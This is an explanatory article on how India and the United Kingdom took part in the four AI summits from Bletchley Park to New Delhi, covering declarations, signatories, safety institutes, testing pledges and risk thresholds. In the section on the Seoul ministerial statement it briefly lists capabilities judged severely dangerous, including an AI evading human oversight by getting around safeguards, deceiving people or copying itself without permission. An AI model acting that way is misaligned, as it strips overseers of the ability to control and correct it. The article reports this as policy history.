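# India and the United Kingdom at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

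## The four summits and what each country wanted from them

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Britain held the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house in southern England where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed over the next 27 months. The series has no permanent secretariat or founding charter. Each host has chosen its meeting's name and agenda, and each meeting has produced at least one text that governments could join or decline.

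India and the United Kingdom are the only countries to have hosted or co-chaired two of the four summits. Britain hosted the first and co-chaired the second with South Korea; India co-chaired the third with France and hosted the fourth. Both governments joined the main texts of the first and fourth summits, but India did not join the leaders' text at Seoul, and Britain did not join the Paris statement.

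| Date | Place | Official name | Hosts or chairs | Main text | India signed | UK signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | UK | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and UK | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | No | Yes |
| | | | | Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | Yes | Yes |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France and India | Paris statement | Yes | No |
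| 18–19 February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | India | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes |

"Signed" is an imprecise word for how countries backed the declarations. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, ends with a list of "countries represented", and the New Delhi text ends with a list of endorsers. Such lists can grow after a summit, as when New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the meeting. The Indian state broadcaster's report of 21 February 2026, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), gives 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers of the New Delhi text. The copy of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade has 89 names, including India and the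 UK, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

The New Delhi declaration's title gives the dates as 18–19 February, but the wider event ran until the 20th. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the text came out late on the 21st, a day after most people expected it.

### The documents and their legal force

At these summits, a declaration is a text that governments agree on as a group and issue in the first person plural. A ministerial statement is the same kind of text at a lower rank. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit (2024) declaration on 21 May, and ministers from a much larger group agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) the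 next day. The British press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, put that larger group at 27 nations.

The host country writes a chair's statement and is responsible for it, and the other participants do not have to accept every line. Britain issued several at Bletchley Park. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gave a general account of the meeting. The *roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) collected notes from the discussion sessions, and the government added that it was publishing them as chair and that they were not British policy. The *Safety Testing* (2023) statement is also a chair's text, but it names the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, as having recognised the importance of working together on testing. It therefore shows who supported Britain on the issue, although it lacks the standing of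 an agreed declaration.

Voluntary company commitments are promises by the firms that build AI systems. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders "note" these commitments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without adopting them. Governments were not parties to the commitments, so neither India nor Britain could sign or decline them.

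None of these documents is a treaty, which would bind states under international law, usually after they ratified it. The Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and New Delhi texts have no clauses on ratification or entry into force, and no procedure for handling a breach. Their wording is also mild. At Bletchley Park governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", often "as appropriate", and the Seoul ministers "plan to" share good practice. The New Delhi text is milder still, as each of its seven thematic parts describes whatever charter, platform or set of principles it mentions as "voluntary". The Seoul ministers referred to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which are treaties, but only to affirm duties that states already had.

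A government therefore gave up very little in law by signing, and avoided no legal duty by declining. The lists of signatories are evidence of political positions, because they show which description of AI and its dangers each government was willing to support publicly, and alongside which others.

### What Britain wanted in 2023

The British government built the first summit around "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the meeting, used the term for "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of work and that equal or surpass the best models of the day. A discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, gave as examples the large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The paper added that later frontier systems might rest on some other technology.

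The models this definition covers change as the technology improves, because a model counts as frontier only by comparison with the best of its time. The participants at Bletchley Park had GPT-4 and its equivalents in mind, and those models had long since fallen behind the frontier by the time delegates met in New Delhi. Britain also wanted to cover some "narrow" systems, built for one task or a few, that could be dangerous in their own right. The Bletchley Declaration has almost the same wording on both points, so India and the other signatories accepted Britain's definition.

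Within that subject, the government focused on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as using a model to help prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control, the danger from advanced systems that fail to follow human values and intentions. Four of the summit's five stated objectives dealt with safety research, safety measures or cooperation on frontier risk. The fifth was to showcase how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world. Britain limited the meeting to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused.

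The same introduction listed what Britain was leaving out: misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the potential for mass automation. The government denied that it was playing these down. It argued that covering them at the summit would duplicate work already being done by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe, the Hiroshima AI Process begun by the G7 countries, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

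In practice the boundary was less strict. In the speech published as *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan, then the technology secretary, listed four themes for the first morning: risks to global safety and security, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. The last theme included some of what the introduction had set aside. Donelan also admitted that the participants disagreed. She said some risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarizing". She announced that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France another in a year, but did not mention India as a future host.

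### What India wanted in 2023

India held the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2023 and hosted its leaders in New Delhi that September. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on the sidelines, less than eight weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The Indian account of the meeting, narendramodi.in's *PM Modi and PM Sunak meet on the sidelines of the G20* (2023), lists defence, technology and climate change among the areas of cooperation but does not mention AI.

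Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for electronics and information technology, represented India at the summit. In a post beforehand, which the news agency ANI quoted in *UK hosts world's first AI safety summit*, he looked forward to discussing how AI could "transform lives of citizens" and stimulate the digital economy, while ensuring the safety and trust of "DigitalNagriks". *Nagrik* is Hindi for citizen, and Indian ministers use "DigitalNagriks" for people who rely on online services. He thus wanted to keep ordinary users safe, while the British introduction began with what the most powerful models might do in the hands of an attacker or outside human control.

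ANI also reported that he was to join the first day's session on misuse of frontier AI, which covered biological and cyber threats. On the second day he was to discuss a framework for cooperation among like-minded countries and give India's view of disinformation and election security. Misinformation was among the subjects Britain had assigned to other forums.

India was about to chair one of those forums, GPAI. It was a partnership of governments and outside experts, with 29 member countries, that supported research and practical projects on AI policy. Modi opened a GPAI summit in New Delhi on 12 December 2023, and India served as the partnership's lead chair in 2024 (Digital India programme, Indian government, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*). Under the British division of labour, Bletchley Park would deal with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and India would soon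 lead one of the bodies responsible for much of the rest. This gave India a reason to attend a narrow summit without dropping its own agenda, although no Indian statement from 2023 describes it that way.

Britain published a full statement of scope with reasons, while the evidence for India's position is a minister's short post and a news agency's preview of his schedule. These sources show a difference of emphasis, but not that India opposed the British agenda. Chandrasekhar was due to take part in the session on misuse, and India joined the Declaration.

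They also do not settle how much weight India then gave to public services or to access to AI for poorer countries. Both appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions health, education and food security and welcomes help for developing countries in building AI capacity. That passage fits India's interests, but the declaration is a joint text, and it is not clear from it who asked for the passage. Access was clearly an Indian theme by 2026, when the hosts in New Delhi made sharing AI resources one of the summit's seven pillars.

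### Governments and institutions since 2023

Modi has led India throughout the period, while Britain has had three prime ministers. Sunak, a Conservative, was in office for Bletchley Park and Seoul. The government's programme for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists him as co-chair of the leaders' session with President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea. Keir Starmer took office for Labour in July 2024 and was prime minister during the Paris and New Delhi summits. Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him on 20 July 2026, as Lawless (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*. A Conservative government therefore joined the Seoul Declaration and a Labour government declined the Paris statement, which makes it harder to treat "Britain's position" as one thing.

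Burnham has not yet attended a summit in the series, but he has returned to the theme of the first one. In November 2026 he called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact".

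The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is one of two British institutions that recur in the history of the summits. Sunak created it in February 2023, and Donelan was its secretary of state at Bletchley Park. Burnham broke it up two days after taking office. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, the central department that serves the prime minister. A renamed business department took on science and innovation, and the culture department took on telecoms and online safety.

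The AI Security Institute also moved to the Cabinet Office. Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Starmer's renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test advanced models, study how they behave and advise ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who now attends cabinet, wrote in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it had over a hundred technical experts. In late November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, briefed Burnham on growing risks in a public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

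The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), a separate ministry since 2016, is India's lead body. Its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an Indian AI Safety Institute in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for developing AI, and still had no settled form in late 2026. That October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, counted 13 projects under the heading of safe and trusted AI. Business Standard reported in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution", which implies that this had not yet happened. A few days earlier, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, had treated the institute as something India did not yet have.

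In the same Business Standard report, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", a standard test of how safe a model is. Policy has moved slowly too. In October 2026, Vaishnaw promised to release a consultation paper on AI within a month. The Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) that the paper had not appeared by 6 December and that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models.

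Britain had a public body for testing models from the month of the first summit, while India had none during the two summits that Britain led. The ministers at Seoul allowed for such differences by referring to cooperation among "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", wording that a country without an institute could sign.

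## India at the British-led summits: Bletchley Park and Seoul

At Bletchley Park, Chandrasekhar spoke mainly about making internet platforms accountable. In his speech on 1 November 2023, he said that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation over the previous 10 to 15 years, causing the toxicity and misinformation on social media. He did not want AI to go the same way. *We should not let AI spread misinformation* (2023), a report by the Indian news agency IANS carried in DT Next, says that he asked for safety, trust and legal accountability from the companies behind the technology. He was also enthusiastic about AI, calling it a "kinetic enabler" of India's digital economy, which he said was growing two and a half to three times as fast as the rest of GDP.

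On the second day he joined two ministerial sessions, according to IndiaAI (2023), the Indian government's AI portal. One was about future collaboration and building a shared understanding of frontier risks. The other was about the opportunities of AI, where he talked about improving public services. ANI had expected him at the first day's session on misuse, but IndiaAI's account does not cover that session, so it is unclear whether he went. India did not chair any of the eight roundtables on the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the collected notes from those discussions, lists ministers from Canada and Singapore and a scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the chairs.

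Chandrasekhar also met ministers from Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. He and Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI and intellectual property, discussed "user harm" from AI and promised to work together on it in the coming months. After his meeting with the Dutch minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, he called for democratic nations to agree on the "do's and don'ts of AI". According to OpenGov Asia (2023), he wanted an institutional framework between countries to set limits for platforms.

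He invited every country at the summit to New Delhi that December, for the GPAI summit and a separate Indian AI event. Britain's summary as chair records that participants welcomed India's coming chairmanship of GPAI. At the New Delhi summit, GPAI's ministers issued a declaration that stressed the partnership's independent identity and called it a "nodal initiative", or hub, for cooperation on AI. But GPAI's members met again in New Delhi in July 2024 and, according to GPAI's report on the meeting, agreed to an integrated partnership with the OECD, which would begin with 44 countries. India does not belong to the OECD, so it entered the new arrangement as a GPAI member.

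### What India accepted in the Bletchley Declaration

The Declaration names misuse and loss of control, the two dangers that Britain had put first. The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying other risks such as disinformation. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". By signing, India accepted the British view of extreme risk. The text also calls bias, privacy and deceptive content "critically important", so it covers some of the harms that Chandrasekhar had stressed and Britain had planned to leave to other forums.

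The Declaration gives developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluation. Governments also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not set a standard for the tests or say who should check the results. Chandrasekhar's speech was in one respect tougher than the Declaration he endorsed. He had warned about innovation getting ahead of the law, while the signatories agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

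The signatories also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of scientific research on frontier safety, according to the text published by the UK government. This commitment covered research through existing and new forums but did not create an organisation. In their national policies, governments planned to develop evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise, while recognising that their approaches might differ. India could therefore agree to the whole agenda without promising to found its own institute.

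### The smaller group

On 2 November the summit split into two tracks. Donelan chaired one, to which Britain invited ministers from all 28 countries. Sunak chaired the other, for a smaller group of governments and the companies building the most advanced models. Six days later Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described Sunak's meeting to MPs as a "like-mindeds-only" session and a "G7-plus-plus track" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, hearing transcript, 2023). The second phrase is accurate, since the members were the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) and the EU, plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

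This group produced the safety-testing statement. Its governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring external evaluation of frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to invest in public testing capacity, exchange staff, work towards shared testing methods and later develop shared standards. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release, but in the statement the companies and governments only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests.

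According to the UK government's text of the statement, the participants planned to share test results, where they could do so safely, with countries outside the group where a model would be in use. They also intended to help developing countries build testing capabilities. India could have benefited from both, but the participating governments would work out the methods.

The same ten countries and the EU came together again on 21 May 2024, in an online session for leaders at the Seoul summit. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they supported the creation or expansion of AI safety institutes and promised to encourage networks between them. They attached a Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety, which refers back to the testing statement from Bletchley Park. The text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), lists steps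 the governments might take:

- sharing information about the capabilities, limitations and risks of models
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging tests and datasets, or creating them jointly
- setting up shared technical resources

The leaders also stated an ambition to build an international network "among key partners". India did not join either text.

### The ministers' text at Seoul and risk thresholds

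India joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day, but the public record does not show who represented it. The UK government's list of participants includes India but names only governments and organisations, not delegates. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists India at the ministers' sessions without naming its representative. India's presence is worth noting because eight countries that joined the statement, including Indonesia and Kenya, are missing from the British list. China is on both lists but did not join the statement.

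The main addition to Bletchley was on risk thresholds. A threshold in this sense is a level of risk, or a particular capability, at which a model would be severely dangerous unless its developer took precautions. It gives a general worry a form that testers can check, because they can ask whether a given model has reached it. The ministers described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks:

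- giving meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission

The ministers at Seoul planned to identify thresholds together with companies, researchers and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government said this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. That fairly describes an agreement to start work, but the ministers did not set any thresholds at Seoul. They listed factors an assessment might consider, such as a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it, but gave no measurements or cut-off points.

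Neither the Seoul Declaration nor the Statement of Intent mentions thresholds for governments to set, so India signed a more specific text on this subject than the leaders did. India also accepted a milder form of the testing pledge it had not been part of at Bletchley Park. The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit recognised a growing role in "promoting credible external evaluations" of potentially dangerous frontier models developed in their jurisdictions. The two groups' texts compare as follows.

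| Subject | Texts India joined | Texts of the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| External testing | Promote it for models that could pose severe risks | See that it happens, before and after release |
| Sharing between governments | Good practice and evaluation datasets | Test results, information about models, jointly created tests |
| Building expertise | Develop public capability and support inclusive research | Invest in public testing, exchange staff, create or expand institutes |
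| Risk thresholds | Identify them, with proposals before Paris | No provision |
| Institutions | Partnerships between institutes or "other relevant institutions" | An international network among "key partners" |

India differed from the smaller group mostly in practical cooperation. It agreed with the group about which dangers mattered, and by May 2024 it had also agreed that governments should promote outside testing. But it was not among the governments that planned to exchange results and design the tests.

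Indian diplomats have since spoken well of the early summits and have not treated them as a rival project. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN later described Bletchley Park as "a necessary starting point" and credited Seoul with widening the discussion to ethics, inclusion and responsible deployment.

### Why India was outside the smaller group

The summit texts do not explain India's absence, but the best evidence suggests that it resulted from the hosts' choice of guests. Clifford said that Britain had always intended to hold a separate session for countries with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation", because the planned testing was intrusive. The UK government's summary as chair similarly refers to the participants' "existing close partnership". The Seoul leaders' session was also by invitation. According to *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the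 Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wong joined at the invitation of Yoon and Sunak.

The MPs had asked Clifford about China, however, and part of his answer does not apply to India. He argued that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western companies did not serve customers inside it, so the two sides had little to test together. But Indians were already using ChatGPT and other Western systems. The condition about security cooperation may have counted against India, but neither Clifford nor the chair's summary applied it to India by name.

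India's lack of a frontier developer is a weaker explanation. The testing statement does concern governments and the companies "developing AI within their countries", and India had no company on the list of ten, but neither did most of the governments present. Eight of the companies were American, Google DeepMind was based in London with an American parent, and Mistral AI was French. Australia, Singapore and Italy took part without a company on the list.

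Chandrasekhar's rank may have kept India out of Sunak's session at Bletchley Park. According to the chair's summary, the session was for "world leaders and their deputies", and Chandrasekhar was a minister of state, a junior rank in the Indian government. It is impossible to tell from this whether India missed the session because it sent a junior minister, or sent one because Modi had not been invited. The leaders at Seoul met online, so Modi would not have had to travel.

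However, he was in the middle of an election. Indians voted in stages from 19 April to 1 June 2024, and the Seoul summit fell between two of the polling days. A month before voting began, India had sent a minister of state, Rajkumar Ranjan Singh, to a conference in Seoul on AI, digital technology and democracy, as the Embassy of India in Seoul (2024) reported. The election is therefore a plausible reason for a low profile in May, but it does not explain why the same group had already formed without India in November 2023.

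India might also have preferred wider forums. It was about to chair GPAI, and the IANS report of Chandrasekhar's speech cites Modi's view that a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, should guide the future of technology. But Chandrasekhar spoke of agreement "among democratic nations", which implies a smaller set of countries than the Bletchley signatories, who included China. There is also little sign that India objected to the group's policies. The Seoul Declaration backs the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and in July 2024 a Japanese vice-minister said India had been one of the first countries to join the Friends Group supporting that process.

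More recently, India has joined a small AI group of almost the same size. On 15 November 2026 it signed a US-led declaration on securing AI supply chains, together with Britain and eight other countries, as reported in Prokerala's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). This shows that India has no fixed objection to select groups, but it is weak evidence of what India wanted in 2023, because the declaration came three years after Bletchley Park and is mainly about chips, minerals and manufacturing.

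### The network of institutes

The network that the leaders proposed at Seoul began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. India is not on the membership list in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the change.

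The list of members was the same shortly before the New Delhi summit, where they planned to meet, so India was about to host a network that it did not belong to. No announcement of its joining has come to light since. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what the members had agreed before the summit, including that testers should consider how models perform across languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from one place to another. This matters a great deal to India because it has many languages, and the Seoul ministers had made a similar point.

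Kenya's membership shows that the network was open to countries outside the original group. Kenya had joined the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, as India had, but had joined neither of the leaders' texts. India's more obvious difficulty is that its own institute still has no settled form. In October 2026 the opinion article in the Hindustan Times warned that if India waited, others would decide what AI safety meant for the developing world.

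Some Indian researchers have looked for partners elsewhere. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (2026) listed the launch of a Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation in the programme for the New Delhi summit week, with the Centre for Responsible AI India among the organisers. The network is made up of research and civil society organisations and does not give the Indian government a seat alongside the state institutes.

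### The International AI Safety Report

India has been formally involved in the International AI Safety Report, the other lasting product of Bletchley Park, from the beginning. On 2 November 2023, while the smaller group discussed testing, ministers in the wider track agreed to support what was then called a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it and provided the secretariat. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists India among the supporting countries.

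The report summarises existing research on what frontier models can do and what risks they pose, and does not recommend policies. Bengio works with a group of academics who write it, and an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the participating countries advises them. Clifford told MPs that the arrangement was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. He expected governments to nominate mostly academics, and said this would allow all the countries to take part "in an equal way".

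An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared just before the Seoul summit. At the summit, India and the other signatories of the Ministerial Statement resolved to work together on future reports. The first full edition, published in January 2025, lists Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, as India's representative on the report's expert advisory panel.

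## Britain at the summits India led: Paris and New Delhi

Modi co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025 with President Emmanuel Macron of France. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh of MeitY and Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs, led a working group on AI governance that met for seven months. Its members were 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* called for a "strong, inclusive global governance framework", but they used "governance" to cover codes of conduct, voluntary commitments and open standards as well as regulation. They also admitted that the group's talks on how different countries' standards and policies should fit together had been inconclusive. The group compiled a review of existing initiatives but did not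 publish it, because it could not verify what the organisations had written about their own work.

In his speech Modi asked for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" that would address risks and build trust. He added that governance was also about promoting innovation and using it for the global good. According to The Wire, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, told a press briefing that the "focus has to be primarily on innovation, and regulation currently is secondary". India was therefore asking for international cooperation without promising new rules at home.

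Modi also offered to host the next summit. The Élysée Palace, the French president's office, confirmed India as the next host when the Paris meeting closed, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). Krishnan welcomed the summit as a "re-balancing of the approach towards AI" and expected the Indian meeting later in 2025, but it took place the following February.

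### Britain's refusal in Paris

The signatories of the short Paris statement wanted to reduce digital divides, make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and limit its environmental impact. They also wanted international cooperation to "promote coordination in global AI governance". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, found few concrete actions in the statement. The main ones were a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. About 60 countries and regional bodies signed, including China, but the United States and Britain declined.

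Starmer did not attend, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, represented Britain. On the closing day Downing Street said Britain had refused to sign the summit statement because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). In a written answer in March, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technology minister Feryal Clark stressed that the government agreed with much of the statement and said Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security.

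No known public record shows the wording Britain wanted. In April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the House of Lords which words the government would have removed. Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In a July letter to another peer, a minister repeated only the two general reasons (Twycross, 2025).

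In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly" the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said Britain risked its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. In the same article, the trade body UKAI cautiously supported the refusal to sign and hoped for more pragmatic policies on energy and continued work with American partners.

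Britain's objections have some support elsewhere. Singh and Verdier's account of their working group shows that the participants had left much about governance unsettled. On security, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it considered the statement vague and unambitious. Days after the summit, Britain also changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name, which is consistent with the reason it gave for not signing.

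Downing Street denied the widespread suspicion that Britain was simply following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said. Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Alex Norris, a minister, also denied it the next morning in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025). CSIS's analysis also attributes the two refusals to very different motives. The Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity and the environment.

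The other texts Britain backed in Paris are better evidence than the denials. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists Britain as one of ten governments supporting a coalition on the environmental effects of AI. The list includes neither the United States nor India. So Britain was willing to support a text on one of the subjects that reportedly put the Americans off.

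Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also co-signed *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), an analysis of attacks on AI systems and their supply chains led by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Ministers gave different totals for these side agreements. Twycross's letter mentions only sustainability and cybersecurity, while Clark's answer adds a third on the workforce. Published lists confirm the first two, but Clark did not name the third.

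### The British delegation in New Delhi

A year later David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, led the British delegation to New Delhi with Narayan, the AI minister. They brought universities and companies, including Nscale, Faculty AI and Holistic AI. Unlike the small, closed meeting at Bletchley Park, the New Delhi summit was open to the public, and estimates of attendance run from 250,000 to 600,000.

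The British message was mostly about growth and public services. Ministers planned to present AI as an "engine of renewal" that would help doctors diagnose faster and businesses create jobs, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026). Lammy also wanted "robust and fair safety standards". Narayan argued that although the biggest laboratories might be American or Chinese, India and Britain could become the best places in the world to adopt AI. This focus on adoption was close to India's own theme of putting AI to use. He told Eastern Eye that the two countries could learn from each other in areas such as health care and should shape responsible AI together.

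Lammy and Narayan came with support for three projects under AI for Development, a programme that Britain runs with Canada and other partners:

- The Asian AI4D Observatory supports responsible AI and its governance across South and Southeast Asia, including India.
- The Masakhane African Languages Hub aims to make AI work in 40 African languages, for up to 700 million people.
- A computing hub at the University of Cape Town will give African developers access to the processing power they need.

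The £58 million that the government advertised is Britain's total contribution to the programme, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The government did not say how much each project would receive. The projects addressed two of India's main concerns, access to computing and better AI performance in neglected languages.

On 20 February Lammy and Narayan announced new backers for the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research into making advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and with support from Microsoft and others the fund passed £27 million. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The supporters named in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* include public bodies from Canada and Australia but none from India. Bengio presented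 the new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. The British announcements mention no British role in running any of the summit's seven working groups.

Sunak, by then a former prime minister, returned as a keynote speaker. He also discussed the geopolitics of AI governance with Lammy at a British High Commission reception on 19 February, described in the UK government's *UK showcase demonstrates AI leadership and partnership with India* (2026). Because the two men came from opposing parties, the event suggested some continuity in British policy, though Sunak no longer spoke for the government. Eastern Eye's *Sunak says India-UK AI alliance can ‘raise the floor for humanity’* reports that at a later event in London he praised India for setting up its own AI security institute and urged the two countries' institutes to work together the way intelligence services share information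 about terrorism. India's institute had yet to take a settled form, however.

### What the New Delhi Declaration contains

India organised the summit around three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", or pillars. In the Declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), each pillar has a short passage and at least one voluntary product.

| Pillar | Voluntary product |
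|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for spreading successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International network of institutions using AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
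| Human capital | Principles on reskilling and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |

The endorsers mostly "take note" of these products rather than join them. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter in its own right, for example, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

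The endorsers begin the security passage by calling secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They value security here because it encourages people to use AI. They then say that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", but don't specify those aspects. They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The passage ends with the Trusted AI Commons.

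"Security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting the systems from attack, whereas Britain's complaint in Paris was about the threat that AI poses to national security. The passage does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, a role for governments in testing models, or the risk thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul.

The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "safety". Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul Declaration and six in the Paris statement. The New Delhi working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", but the New Delhi Declaration uses "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project renamed. The public record does not show who asked for the change.

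The change came before the summit. On 10 February the Council of the European Union sent member states' officials a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its security passage is identical to the final one, and the rest differs only in small corrections and the list of endorsers. If Britain negotiated over the substance, it either finished before that date or failed to change the text afterwards.

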